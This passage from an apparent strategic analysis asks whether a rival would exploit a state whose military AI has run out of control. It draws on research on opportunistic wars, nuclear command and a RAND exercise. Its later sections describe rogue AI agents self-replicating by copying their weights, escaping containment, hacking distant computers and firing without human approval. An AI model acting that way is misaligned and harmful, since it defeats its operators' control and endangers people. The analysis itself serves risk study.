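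The theory therefore predicts predation in 1989–90. *Not Necessarily Done When You've Won*, a War on the Rocks review of Shifrinson's book, explains that on this theory Washington's best response was to weaken the Soviet Union as much as it could. The reviewer calls this a strong claim that goes against much of the scholarship, because it applies even when the declining state is cooperative and its decline is already making the rising state safer.

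American policy was arguably one of restraint. President Bush avoided celebrating when the Berlin Wall fell, because he didn't want to embarrass the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev or provoke a crackdown. When Gorbachev imposed an economic blockade on Lithuania in the spring of 1990, Bush declined to punish him. American officials negotiated arms reductions with the Soviet government and generally treated its survival as desirable.

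The United States showed restraint over Germany only in the sense that it did not use force. It pressed for a reunited Germany inside NATO and got it in October 1990. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its troops from the east of the country, where it had kept its strongest forces in Europe for more than forty years. It received promises and a good deal of West German money in return, but the United States still gained more through negotiation than most countries have gained by war.

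Attacking was also probably never a realistic option. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons throughout, so American leaders gave up little by deciding against it. The case is therefore weak evidence that a powerful state will pass up a war it could win, but better evidence about how a state exploits a rival's weakness when a deal is possible. Soviet decline was slow and looked lasting, and in those conditions the previous section's model predicts a peaceful agreement that favours the stronger state.

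Shifrinson's theory is about decline over years, so it applies only loosely to a collapse that might last weeks. But its question about usefulness still applies fairly well. If Brant and Calder both fear a fourth country, Brant may prefer to help a paralysed Calder recover. If they fear only each other, Calder's sudden weakness puts it in the bottom right corner of the table, where a rival has the most reason to act quickly.

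### What happens around civil wars

Two cases are too few to show how often states exploit a rival's internal troubles. In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Lebow asked whether states act on them. *Preying on the Misfortune of Others* (Clark, Fordham and Nordstrom, 2011) examines when states exploit their opponents' domestic troubles. Some of the most detailed statistics come from *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* (2008), in which Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz studied disputes between states when at least one of them was in a civil war.

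They looked at pairs of states that are neighbours or include a major power, year by year from 1946 to 2001. For each pair and year they recorded whether a new militarised dispute began, meaning that one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. Moving troops to a border counts, so most of these disputes are far from wars. They repeated the comparison with three different lists of civil wars:

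| List of civil wars | New disputes per year, pairs with a civil war | New disputes per year, other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Uppsala | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Fearon and Laitin | 3.1% | 2.0% |

After controlling for distance, relative strength, alliances, trade and type of government, the study found that a civil war raised the risk of a dispute by 50–80%. Some pairs of countries might simply be prone to both kinds of violence, so the study also compared each pair only with itself at other times. In that test, the odds of a dispute were 1.6 to 1.9 times as high during a civil war.

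States in civil wars start more disputes and are also targeted in more. Based on the Uppsala list of civil wars, a state started a dispute against a given rival in 2.1% of the years when the rival had a civil war and 1.0% of other years. That is roughly double, but the increase is closer to 60% after controlling for other factors.

So far this looks like what one would expect if states attack weakened rivals. To find out why the disputes had happened, Gleditsch and colleagues then read up on 431 pairs of opponents whose disputes coincided with a civil war on the Correlates of War list. They classified each by what the dispute was about. The figures below include only the states that were involved from the first day:

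| What happened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An outside state used force to help the rebels | 49 | 14.6% |
| The state in civil war used force abroad against rebels or their hosts, or a neighbour acted to deter it | 78 | 23.2% |
| The fighting spilled over, or a neighbour acted to prevent this | 29 | 8.6% |
| An outside state acted over an unrelated issue ("potential opportunism") | 54 | 16.1% |
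| The state in civil war acted over an unrelated issue ("potential diversion") | 96 | 28.6% |
| Both states were intervening in a third country, or the dispute concerned another civil war | 30 | 9.0% |

The authors call the fourth and fifth groups only "potential" because they didn't judge whether the timing was related to the civil war. A border dispute that would have flared up anyway counts as potential opportunism if it happened during a civil war. They consider Iraq's attack on Iran a plausible case of actual opportunism. They classify the Taiwan crisis of 1958 as potential diversion because China was fighting rebels in Tibet at the time, but they doubt that this influenced China's leaders.

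Their main argument is that the first three groups in the table can account for all the excess disputes during civil wars. Pairs with a civil war had 286 new disputes, roughly 150 more than the 140 or so they would have had at the rate of the other pairs. The three groups add up to 156. The match is looser than it looks because the two counts use somewhat different samples. But they also removed those three groups and found that pairs with a civil war then had disputes at a rate of just over 2% a year, about the same as the other pairs.

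Opportunistic attacks may still happen. The paper notes that civil wars might cause some attacks over unrelated issues and prevent about as many others. For example, one state might seize a disputed valley because its rival's army is busy, while another might put off a similar quarrel until it knows who will govern next door. The data can show only that the two effects roughly cancel out.

The result also depends on how the paper defines opportunism. The paper lists weakening a rival and gaining a military advantage over it among the reasons states help foreign rebels. Most people would call that exploiting an internal crisis, but the paper counts it as intervention. Its result therefore seems to be narrower than "states don't exploit civil wars". States apparently don't, on balance, use a rival's civil war as an occasion to fight over issues unrelated to the war. When they do take advantage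 of a civil war, they often work with local allies.

One smaller result may be more relevant to Calder. The paper included a separate measure of governments in transition or temporarily without working central institutions. After allowing for civil war, this measure had no detectable effect on disputes, so political disorder without armed conflict didn't seem to attract attacks.

### When rivals keep quiet

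Other studies suggest that domestic trouble can make a state's rivals more careful. According to the theory of diversionary war, a leader in trouble at home may start a fight abroad to rally the public. Rivals who believe this have a reason not to give the leader an excuse. In *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* (2005), Benjamin Fordham tested the idea on rivals of the United States, using two data sets of friendly and hostile acts between governments. He found "qualified support" for the claim that likely targets behave more cooperatively when the American economy is doing badly.

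Rivals may overestimate the danger that a troubled leader will start a conflict abroad as a diversion. Feeney (2012), in *Deciding to Divert*, notes that anecdotes support the idea, but large statistical studies haven't found the pattern consistently. Fordham's result requires only that rivals believe in the danger. It also provides little evidence about whether states exploit a rival's military weakness, because high unemployment left American forces intact.

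The severity of the trouble seems to matter too. *Domestic unrest and the initiation of negotiations* (2011) covers long-standing rivals between 1945 and 1995. Anti-government unrest made negotiations between them more likely, but acts that threatened to bring the regime down tended to make them less likely. One explanation is the commitment problem. A rival can still expect a government facing protests to honour an agreement next year, but has less reason to rely on promises from one that may fall next month. Brant might have the same doubt about ministers in Calder who no longer control their drones, even if nobody is trying to overthrow the government.

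Ben-Yehuda's *Opportunity crises* offers the most encouraging evidence for a would-be attacker. It uses a standard data set of international crises from 1918 to 1994 to compare 106 "opportunity" crises with 187 "threat" crises. In a threat crisis both sides feel endangered, whereas in an opportunity crisis the initiator is under much less stress than its target. Opportunity crises had more violent triggers, but the targets then tended to rely on diplomacy and give in, and any violence they used was limited. These crises usually ended in a clear victory for the initiator, through either an agreement it imposed or a unilateral act.

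This looks very different from Lebow's finding that initiators reach their political goals in only about a quarter of their wars. The two findings are probably compatible, because in many of Ben-Yehuda's crises the target gave in before there was much of a war. An initiator can do well if its target concedes, but may face a much longer conflict if the target fights, as Iran did. Ben-Yehuda also found that opportunity crises were more likely than threat crises to lead to further escalation later, which supports the doubt about whether Brant could keep what it took. Her category is also broader than the attacks considered here, since it can include cases where the initiator is calm and the target is alarmed but not in an internal crisis.

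The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Fordham looks at economic weakness and the general tone of relations. Gleditsch and colleagues look at civil wars and any threat or use of force, while Ben-Yehuda starts with crises that already exist. All three results could be true, since a state might stay civil toward a rival in recession, arm the rebels when that rival has a civil war, and win most of the confrontations it deliberately starts.

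### The windows that nobody used

This evidence is hard to turn into a probability that Brant would attack. Opportunity crises made up 106 of Ben-Yehuda's 293 cases, or about 36%, but estimating that probability requires the share of opportunities that ended in an attack, and nobody has a good count of the opportunities. If states had 1,000 comparable opportunities between 1918 and 1994, they used about 11% of them. If they had 5,000, they used about 2%.

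Governments that consider attacking a weakened rival and decide against it leave few records, so they are unlikely to appear in books about windows of opportunity. No state attacked Russia during the Wagner mercenary group's brief mutiny in June 2023, for example, and there may be no minutes of any meeting where ministers decided not to. Even when wars do happen, the records can be very uneven. Scholars can use the archive on Saddam's decisions because a foreign army captured it, but Iran's documents on the Iran-Iraq War are still secret, as Iran Times (2014) observes in an article on a history based on the Iraqi files.

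Data on pairs of states are better evidence, since they include the years in which nothing happened. But a researcher can't tell from the fact of a civil war whether a neighbour thought it could defeat the country. The government may have been using only a tenth of its army against the rebels. A three-week paralysis would also be very hard to detect in annual data, because the other forty-nine weeks of the year would be ordinary.

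A weak state that expects an attack may make concessions before anyone threatens it, and studies that count disputes would miss these cases. None of these studies would count the Soviet withdrawal from Germany as an opportunistic attack, for example. If such concessions are common, the statistics understate how often states profit from a rival's crisis, but not necessarily how often they attack, which is the more relevant figure here.

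### How a technical paralysis differs from a revolution

Most of the evidence comes from revolutions, civil wars and recessions, but a runaway military AI would weaken a state differently. The Iranian revolution changed Iran's aims as well as its ability to fight. *Only friends can betray you* (2021) argues that dramatic political change in one state threatens the interests that other states used to share with it. Leaders of those states then see themselves as losing something and take greater risks to get it back. Iraq and the Shah's Iran had been on tolerable terms since 1975, so Saddam had something to lose when the Shah fell.

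Calder's government would have the same aims after the failure as before it. It wouldn't be calling for revolution in Brant, and its treaty with Dunmore would still be in force. Brant would therefore lack the motive that, on Gause's reading, finally led Iraq to attack Iran in 1980. Brant might still fear that Calder would come back stronger, but it would have had that fear anyway.

There would also be no rebels. In the figures from Gleditsch and colleagues, 127 of the 156 disputes that grew out of a civil war involved outside help for rebels or clashes over where the rebels were based. Only the other 29, the spillover cases, have an obvious counterpart, which is a runaway system firing across a border. This suggests that paralysis would produce fewer disputes than a civil war does, but the argument is weak because a civil war seldom disables most of a country's air force overnight. If Calder's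 collapse is that severe, Brant's military advantage could be far larger than in nearly all of the disputes in the sample.

A powerful state that is busy elsewhere might be a closer comparison, since its government and aims don't change. *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* argues that weak but strongly motivated challengers may treat an American military intervention in another region as a window of opportunity, because they become less sure that the United States can or will respond. This argument applies even without a revolution or rebellion, as long as challengers doubt that the forces that normally deter an attack are available.

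Natural disasters are also like a technical failure in that they are sudden and nobody in government chose them. *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* argues that disasters are more likely to worsen rivalries than to calm them, mainly because leaders who handled the disaster badly have a reason to distract the public with an aggressive foreign policy. That would make Calder the more dangerous of the two. In armed conflicts, which are mostly between a government and rebels, Lawfare's *How Climate Change and Natural Disasters Provide Opportunities for Conflict Resolution* reports that fighting escalated after 29% of climate-related disasters and eased after 33%. The result depended on whether the disaster shifted the balance of power. When one side gained an advantage, usually the rebels, that side stepped up its attacks. This gives some support to the idea that a sudden change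 in strength matters even when politics stay the same, although rebels who are already fighting have much less to decide than a neighbour at peace.

A sudden technical failure gives the attacker less time to prepare, but it also gives the defender less time to recover. Iraq had more than a year and a half to watch Iran weaken, and several weeks of open border clashes to position its army. Brant might have only days. Iran's recovery also took time, and it depended on people who could replace those lost in the purges and on a country so large that the invader could advance for weeks without reaching anything decisive. A released pilot can fly the same afternoon if there is a working aircraft, but volunteers can't replace a radar network or check a million lines of suspect software, and a chain of small islands might fall before many of them arrived. Calder's public may well rally against an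 invasion as Iran's did, but whether this would help to hold the islands depends on how much of Calder's defence still works without the AI.

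## What could the weakened state still do to an attacker?

Any of Calder's submarines that were at sea when its AI failed are still there, and Brant doesn't know where. Their crews can receive orders as long as the old radio link works, so Calder might still be able to destroy several of Brant's cities even if it can't get its aircraft off the ground. Calder also has weapons that never depended on AI, such as sea mines and guns that soldiers aim by hand, and its public may rally as Iran's did after 1980. These would mostly add to Brant's cost of fighting the war, which d already covers. The calculation so far leaves out nuclear retaliation.

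### Why nuclear forces may keep working

Nuclear forces often have their own chain of command. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, describes a dedicated Russian computer system called Kazbek. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a portable Kazbek terminal, the "nuclear briefcase", and the missile forces need a code from at least two of the three before they may fire. If Russia's army lost contact with all its drones, this chain could still work.

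Countries differ in how separate they keep the two systems. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to connect all its commanders includes the nuclear forces. Acton (2019) writes in *For Better or for Worse* that American nuclear command increasingly relies on equipment that conventional forces also use, and that cost-cutting since the Cold War has left it with fewer spare links. If Calder had built its forces this way, the runaway system might have reached the submarines' radio link too.

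A government can also decide in advance what should happen if nobody can reach it. Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, who open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the nuclear analyst Blair (1993) reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair presumed that they still had this authority when he wrote. A runaway AI could cut off contact by itself. But if Brant landed troops on an island, that wouldn't cause nuclear explosions, so delegating authority on these terms would do little to deter it.

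The Soviet Union automated most of this process. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Russians who had designed and operated the system later told Blair that the launches were a test of what is now called Perimeter, or the "dead hand".

In a crisis, the general staff would send part of the missiles' unlock codes to a special radio station, allowing it to operate independently. A small team there had to carry out some mechanical steps, but the rest was automatic. If the station's sensors detected nuclear explosions nearby and a break in communications with the general staff, the equipment would assemble a launch order and transmit it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. Those rockets would launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for half an hour, sending the order to fire straight to the missiles, with no action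 needed from local crews. In the 1984 test, one of these rockets relayed the order in flight, and a missile launched from Kazakhstan in response.

The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Ryabikhin says that its present capabilities are unknown and reports of AI software at its centre are unconfirmed. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two Russians familiar with the project told *Wired* that its purpose was to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early. A leader who knows that retaliation is guaranteed can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

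Calder's ministers would benefit from that reassurance, since they can't trust their radar picture. But one automated system has just turned on them, and they might not want to activate another. Perimeter also responds only to a nuclear attack, so it would do little to protect the islands.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, Dawn reported.

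In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23, which calls for nuclear command to stay entirely under human control. None of the nuclear-armed states supported it, and they objected that its wording was vague. This account comes from Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source that partly relays other outlets' reporting. The article also mentions closed talks on AI risks among the five official nuclear powers.

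President Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government put the military agreement into a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Czech outlet Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the operation as a whole. Nobody has explained how either country would check that the other complies,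 as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

The Lima promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the people who decide may depend on machines for their information. Ryabikhin explains that in Russia's early-warning system, software raises the threat level automatically, and the operator can only argue that the warning is a mistake. A general in Calder could have full control of the launch order and still give it because of a false radar picture. The promise also doesn't prevent a government from delegating the decision to its officers.

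Human control has mixed effects for Brant. If Calder has kept humans in control of its submarines' missiles, the runaway system can't fire them. But whether Calder retaliates then depends on people who may be out of contact, confused or unwilling to start a nuclear war over some islands.

### Adding retaliation to the threshold

Let r be the extra chance of nuclear retaliation that Brant creates by attacking, and L the resulting loss as a multiple of the islands' whole value. Attack then pays when

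**D > d + (1 − δ)(1 − p) + rL.**

Suppose attacking carries a 3% chance of a loss worth ten times the islands. This adds 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 to the threshold. In the one-year window, the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.45, above Brant's temporary advantage of 0.35, so Brant does better by taking Calder's concession. In the five-week window, it rises from 0.105 to about 0.405, and attacking is again the worse choice.

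Ten times the islands' value may be far too low for the loss of a city. With a larger loss, a much smaller chance is enough to deter Brant:

| Loss, as a multiple of the islands' whole value | Highest chance at which attack still pays, one-year window | Same, five-week window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2.45% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.245% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.0245% |

A government that takes the bottom row seriously would need to be more than 99.9% sure that Calder won't retaliate. It's hard to see how any intelligence service could provide that much certainty about a country in chaos.

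Landing on a few outlying islands is probably less likely to provoke a nuclear response than bombing the submarines' bases, but Brant also has less to gain from it. The landing was worth nearly 0.10, so if retaliation would mean a loss of ten times the islands' value, landing is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below about 1%.

The risk r is only the risk that attacking adds. If Brant believes there is a 1% chance that Calder's panicked officers will launch no matter what Brant does, and a 3% chance if it attacks, then r is 2%. In the one-year window, this puts the threshold at exactly 0.35, where Brant is indifferent. Fear that Calder will launch anyway can therefore make attacking look less reckless than it is, especially if Brant's generals claim they can destroy the submarines first.

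### When Brant might think retaliation unlikely

Brant's ministers may doubt that Calder would use nuclear weapons over fish and gas. Russia's 2014 military doctrine, which Ryabikhin quotes, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when the state's existence is under threat. If Calder has a similar policy, a landing on the islands wouldn't come close to meeting that condition. Calder would also have to consider how Brant or its allies might respond.

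But a government in a crisis may not be able to stick to its policy. The economist Thomas Schelling argues that no government can fully determine in advance how it will decide in a crisis. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes situations that a country will probably get out of, but with an appreciable risk that it won't. The 3% is meant to represent this kind of risk, which doesn't require anyone in Calder to have planned a nuclear strike.

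Brant may also hope that the paralysis has spread to Calder's nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that weak points in command systems undermine the assumption, common in the literature on nuclear strategy, that the ability to retaliate after a first strike is easy to obtain. Brant would have some grounds for hope if Calder had connected its nuclear and conventional networks, or if most of its submarines were in port.

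Damage to a command system can also make a launch more likely. A submarine crew that has lost contact with headquarters may not receive an order to fire, but it also can't receive an order to stand down or a message that the explosion on the news was an accident. The effect on r depends on what Calder told its crews to do if they lost contact, which is probably among its best-kept secrets.

Leaders may also overrate their ability to disarm a rival. In a later preface to *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton stresses that the United States could not remove Russia's or China's ability to retaliate. The United States nevertheless plans operations to limit the damage a nuclear enemy could do, and he thinks political leaders might not understand how ineffective these would probably be. If Brant's ministers made that mistake and put r at 1% instead of 3%, no one could show them from past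 cases that 3% was right. The one-year threshold would then be only 0.25, and attacking would seem worthwhile.

### How an attack on ordinary networks can look like a nuclear one

Suppose Brant wants only the islands and does not intend to attack the submarines. To protect its landing force, it jams Calder's military radio and destroys a coastal radar. Calder's nuclear forces may depend on both.

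Specialists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear attack but also alert the defences against conventional missiles, as War on the Rocks explains. An enemy could therefore attack the satellites either to help its conventional missiles get through or to prepare a nuclear strike, and the Americans would have to guess which.

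Acton calls such strikes "incidental attacks". The attacker wants to weaken its opponent's conventional operations but also degrades the opponent's nuclear command. He argues that this danger is growing, because conventional and cyber weapons can reach more of the command network and because China, Russia and the United States all plan to attack such networks in a conventional war. His 2018 article describes several ways in which this could lead to nuclear war:

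- **Crisis instability.** The victim fears losing its nuclear forces unless it uses them quickly. Acton thinks China might adopt a policy of launching under attack during a crisis, in which case strikes on its early-warning system could have this effect.
- **Misinterpreted warning.** The victim takes a strike meant to help a conventional campaign for preparation for a nuclear attack.
- **The damage-limitation window.** The victim worries that once its command system fails, it will be too late to limit the damage of a nuclear war, so it acts while it still can.

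Paralysis would make Calder more likely to misread Brant's actions. With the ordinary network down, Calder's staff might send messages about supplies and troop movements over the submarines' radio link, which would give Brant a purely conventional reason to attack that link. The staff would also have fewer working radars to tell a landing force from a more serious attack, and they might blame Brant for damage the runaway system had caused.

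Even Brant's attempts to find out what has happened could be dangerous. Brant would want to look inside Calder's networks to see whether the collapse is real, and Calder's engineers, already fighting their own AI, would find Brant's intrusion too. Acton warns that the victim could mistake cyber espionage for a destructive attack. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* suggests that governments will be tempted to go beyond spying, because limited or reversible attacks on command systems bring a military advantage and the outside world is unlikely to notice them.

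Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject much of this argument. They think it relies on a false logic of "use it or lose it" and point out that states have often used systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without starting a nuclear war. They have a point about the logic, since a country that fires its missiles to avoid losing them invites the destruction it fears. Their historical evidence is less reassuring for Calder. Those states generally had working command systems and could wait for better information, whereas Calder's officers would be judging an ambiguous attack with equipment they had stopped trusting that week. Still, the record is a good reason to treat the risk of escalation as small, although in the calculation above even a small risk is enough to deter Brant.

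### What Calder does if it expects an attack

So far we have assumed that Calder waits for Brant to decide. In practice, Calder's ministers would start preparing as soon as they thought an attack was likely, and many of their precautions would look threatening to Brant.

Calder's leaders would probably mobilise reserves and move whatever still works towards the islands. They might threaten nuclear retaliation early, before Brant's ships sail, because a threat is one of the few things they can still do without a functioning air force. President Putin made a signal of this kind on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, when he ordered Russia's deterrence forces onto a special regime of combat duty. Russian Life (2025) reports that command centres have worked with extra staff since then. Calder would need the signal more than Russia did, because Russia was the attacker and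 its forces were intact. Brant might also find it harder to tell whether the signal reflected a considered decision.

Calder could also send its remaining submarines to sea or let their captains fire under wider conditions. This would make retaliation more certain, but it would leave more of the decision to people with less information. Hersman, Younis and colleagues note in *On the Radar* that dispersing nuclear weapons to protect them can look escalatory to the other side. Brant would see from satellite images that submarines were leaving port, but not why.

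The precaution most specific to AI is to leave a faulty system running. Suppose the system has cancelled a few orders but most of Calder's aircraft still fly. Engineers want to shut it down for a month to find the fault. If Brant attacked during that month, Calder could expect only 5% of the islands' value instead of its usual 50%. If the shutdown raises the chance of an attack by 20 percentage points, Calder's expected loss is 0.20 × 0.45, or 9% of the islands' value. The ministers would then keep the system on unless they expected it to do more damage than that. If Calder could be confident that Brant would hold back, so that the shutdown added only 5 points, the expected loss would fall to about 2%, and the ministers would have much less reason to risk leaving the system on.

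Ministers are likely to underestimate the damage too, because the danger from the software is unfamiliar, unlike the danger from Brant. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm, even though they had no enemy fleet to worry about. Calder's best protection against this dilemma is to build, before the crisis, the ability to switch its AI off and back on within minutes, or to run without it for a while.

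### Whether fear feeds on itself

Two governments that both prefer peace could still fight because each expects the other to strike. Schelling illustrates this with a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, the homeowner may think that the burglar thinks so, and each further guess of this kind gives both of them more reason to fire.

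Schelling then tests whether this spiral would trap careful decision-makers. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being surprised is worth −h, and simultaneous attacks are worth 0. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or because someone launches its forces by mistake. If h is 0.5, both sides hold back as long as each chance is below 1 − h, or 50%. If either chance is higher, both attack at once. The fears don't build on each other below the limit, because each side can see that the other has no sufficient reason to strike.

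A runaway military AI corresponds almost exactly to the accidental attack in this model, because it raises the chance that Calder's forces will strike without a decision by Calder's government. If a surprise attack is worth only half as much to Brant as peace, Brant could tolerate a fairly high risk of this. If it is worth 95% as much, the limit is 5%, and a few stray missiles might be enough to convince Brant that the risk is higher than that. Calder's ministers, even if calm, would then have reason to attack too, because they would know what Brant had concluded.

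The spiral returns when people act out of fear or on imperfect warnings. A government that fears an attack more will demand less evidence before it responds. It then misses fewer real attacks but reacts to more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then demands less evidence too. Schelling shows that this process may settle down or keep escalating, depending on the numbers. Calder starts from a bad position because, with half its radars out of action, it has to accept more false alarms to keep the same chance of detecting a real attack.

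He also concludes, in favour of helping, that a country may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to achieve surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who put separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. Brant could visibly move its landing ships away from the islands, or give Calder data from its own satellites. Calder might suspect the data, but it could check the position of the ships with a fishing boat.

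### An exercise with American officials

The closest thing to a rehearsal of Calder's position is Robot Insurgency, an exercise from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of the exercise, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior US officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

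The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, among other things. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

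The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. China's engineers would be unlikely to share network data with a government that had just mobilised around Taiwan.

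The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. They were strongly concerned that China or other states might exploit the crisis, and asked for flexible options to deter aggression while the United States was busy. In all four runs, they considered international cooperation, including with China, vital against a rogue AI. They thought a back channel set up beforehand would help. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as hardening military command systems and isolating data centres that might have been compromised.

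This supports the idea that a weakened state may prepare to fight a rival that has done nothing. It is weaker evidence of how strong that tendency would be, because the players talked for two hours without real forces or consequences, and RAND's analysts identified the main themes from notes instead of counting votes. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

Nobody played China, so we can't use the exercise to estimate how likely a rival is to attack. The victim was the United States, which has far more forces to deter an opportunist than Calder does. The agents in the scenario also spread worldwide, which gave China its own reason to cooperate. Brant has no such reason if Calder's system stays inside Calder.

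## Could the runaway system turn on the attacker?

Brant can treat the failure as Calder's problem only if Calder's system can't hurt anyone else. The system might hurt Brant in four ways. It could spread through networks or software that both countries use, or it could fire on Brant's forces when they arrive. Brant's attack could kill or scatter the people who are trying to regain control, leaving the system free to do damage elsewhere. Or Brant could capture a copy and lose control of that too. A system that runs only on Calder's hardware could still hurt Brant in some of these ways, but not all of them.

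### Spreading through shared networks and software

To spread like a computer virus, the system has to run on Brant's machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The agent has to transfer its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), its application code and the software environment they run in. It also needs a connection to Brant's computers, a way past Brant's defences, and computers there that are powerful enough to run it.

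These requirements can slow a system down a lot. Sending one terabyte of weights over a link of 10 megabits per second takes about nine days, and someone may well notice. Over a link a hundred times faster, it takes a little over two hours. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that size may not be a reliable barrier, because frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored computer cluster. It also notes that some systems might copy themselves widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

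If Calder's system needs custom chips and sits in a bunker with no outside connection, Brant faces no risk from this kind of spread. Custom chips alone wouldn't protect Brant, because a system that can't copy itself may still be able to break into distant computers over the internet, which is the kind of harm OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

The two countries' systems might also share the same fault. If Brant bought its drone software from the same company as Calder, or built it on the same model, Brant's system could fail in the same way even if the two systems were never connected. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise noticed that many robots in the United States may have come from abroad, so shutting them down would require help from foreign companies. Brant's ministers should therefore want to know what caused Calder's failure before they rely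 on their own AI to exploit it.

Brant can lower the risk of spread by cutting its links to Calder. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that a substantial share of the near-term danger from AI-enabled cyberattacks comes from poor containment and careless deployment, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure. However, its main example is an operator that failed to contain its own agents, while Brant would have to keep Calder's out. An attack would make that harder, because Brant's hackers would open connections into Calder's networks, and its soldiers would pick up Calder's radios and laptops and perhaps plug them in.

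The NotPetya malware shows how far software can spread through ordinary business links. On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of a Ukrainian tax program to install it on customers' computers. It then spread on its own through stolen passwords and a Windows flaw for which many companies had not installed Microsoft's fix, and it made the data on infected machines unusable. Within hours it had reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. Former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to *Wired* a White House assessment that put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied it. If they were right, the malware also reached the attackers' own country, where the oil company Rosneft reported an attack that day.

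Unlike a runaway military AI, NotPetya was built to spread, took up less than a megabyte, and ran on Windows, which nearly every company used. An AI with a terabyte of weights is about a million times larger and needs much more specialised machines. But NotPetya could use only the methods its developers had built in, while *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) predicts that AI-driven malware will find unknown weaknesses and adapt when defenders respond. NotPetya also crossed borders without anyone invading Ukraine to exploit the chaos, so it is better evidence of the danger Brant faces whether or not it attacks than of the danger an attack would add.

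### Firing on the forces that arrive

Brant's ships could sail into the runaway system's range. The system is tied to Calder's hardware, but that doesn't protect Brant's forces here, because they are going to where the hardware is.

The runaway system could turn on Brant only if it still controls working weapons, can find Brant's ships with its sensors, and can fire without a human's approval. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "affordances" for the means a system has of affecting the world and "permissions" for what its operators have authorised it to do. A system that only plans flights and routes supplies has no weapons among its affordances, so it can't shoot at a landing force, although it might send false orders to soldiers who can. A system that has stopped working is harmless. Drones also need people to refuel and rearm them, and Calder's crews would presumably refuse once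 the drones had started attacking Calder's own depots. The danger might therefore fall a good deal after a few days, but by then Calder could be recovering.

Automatic weapons have hit the wrong targets even when their operators had not lost control. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Calder's system would be more likely to fire on Brant's ships, since Calder's engineers probably trained it to recognise them as targets.

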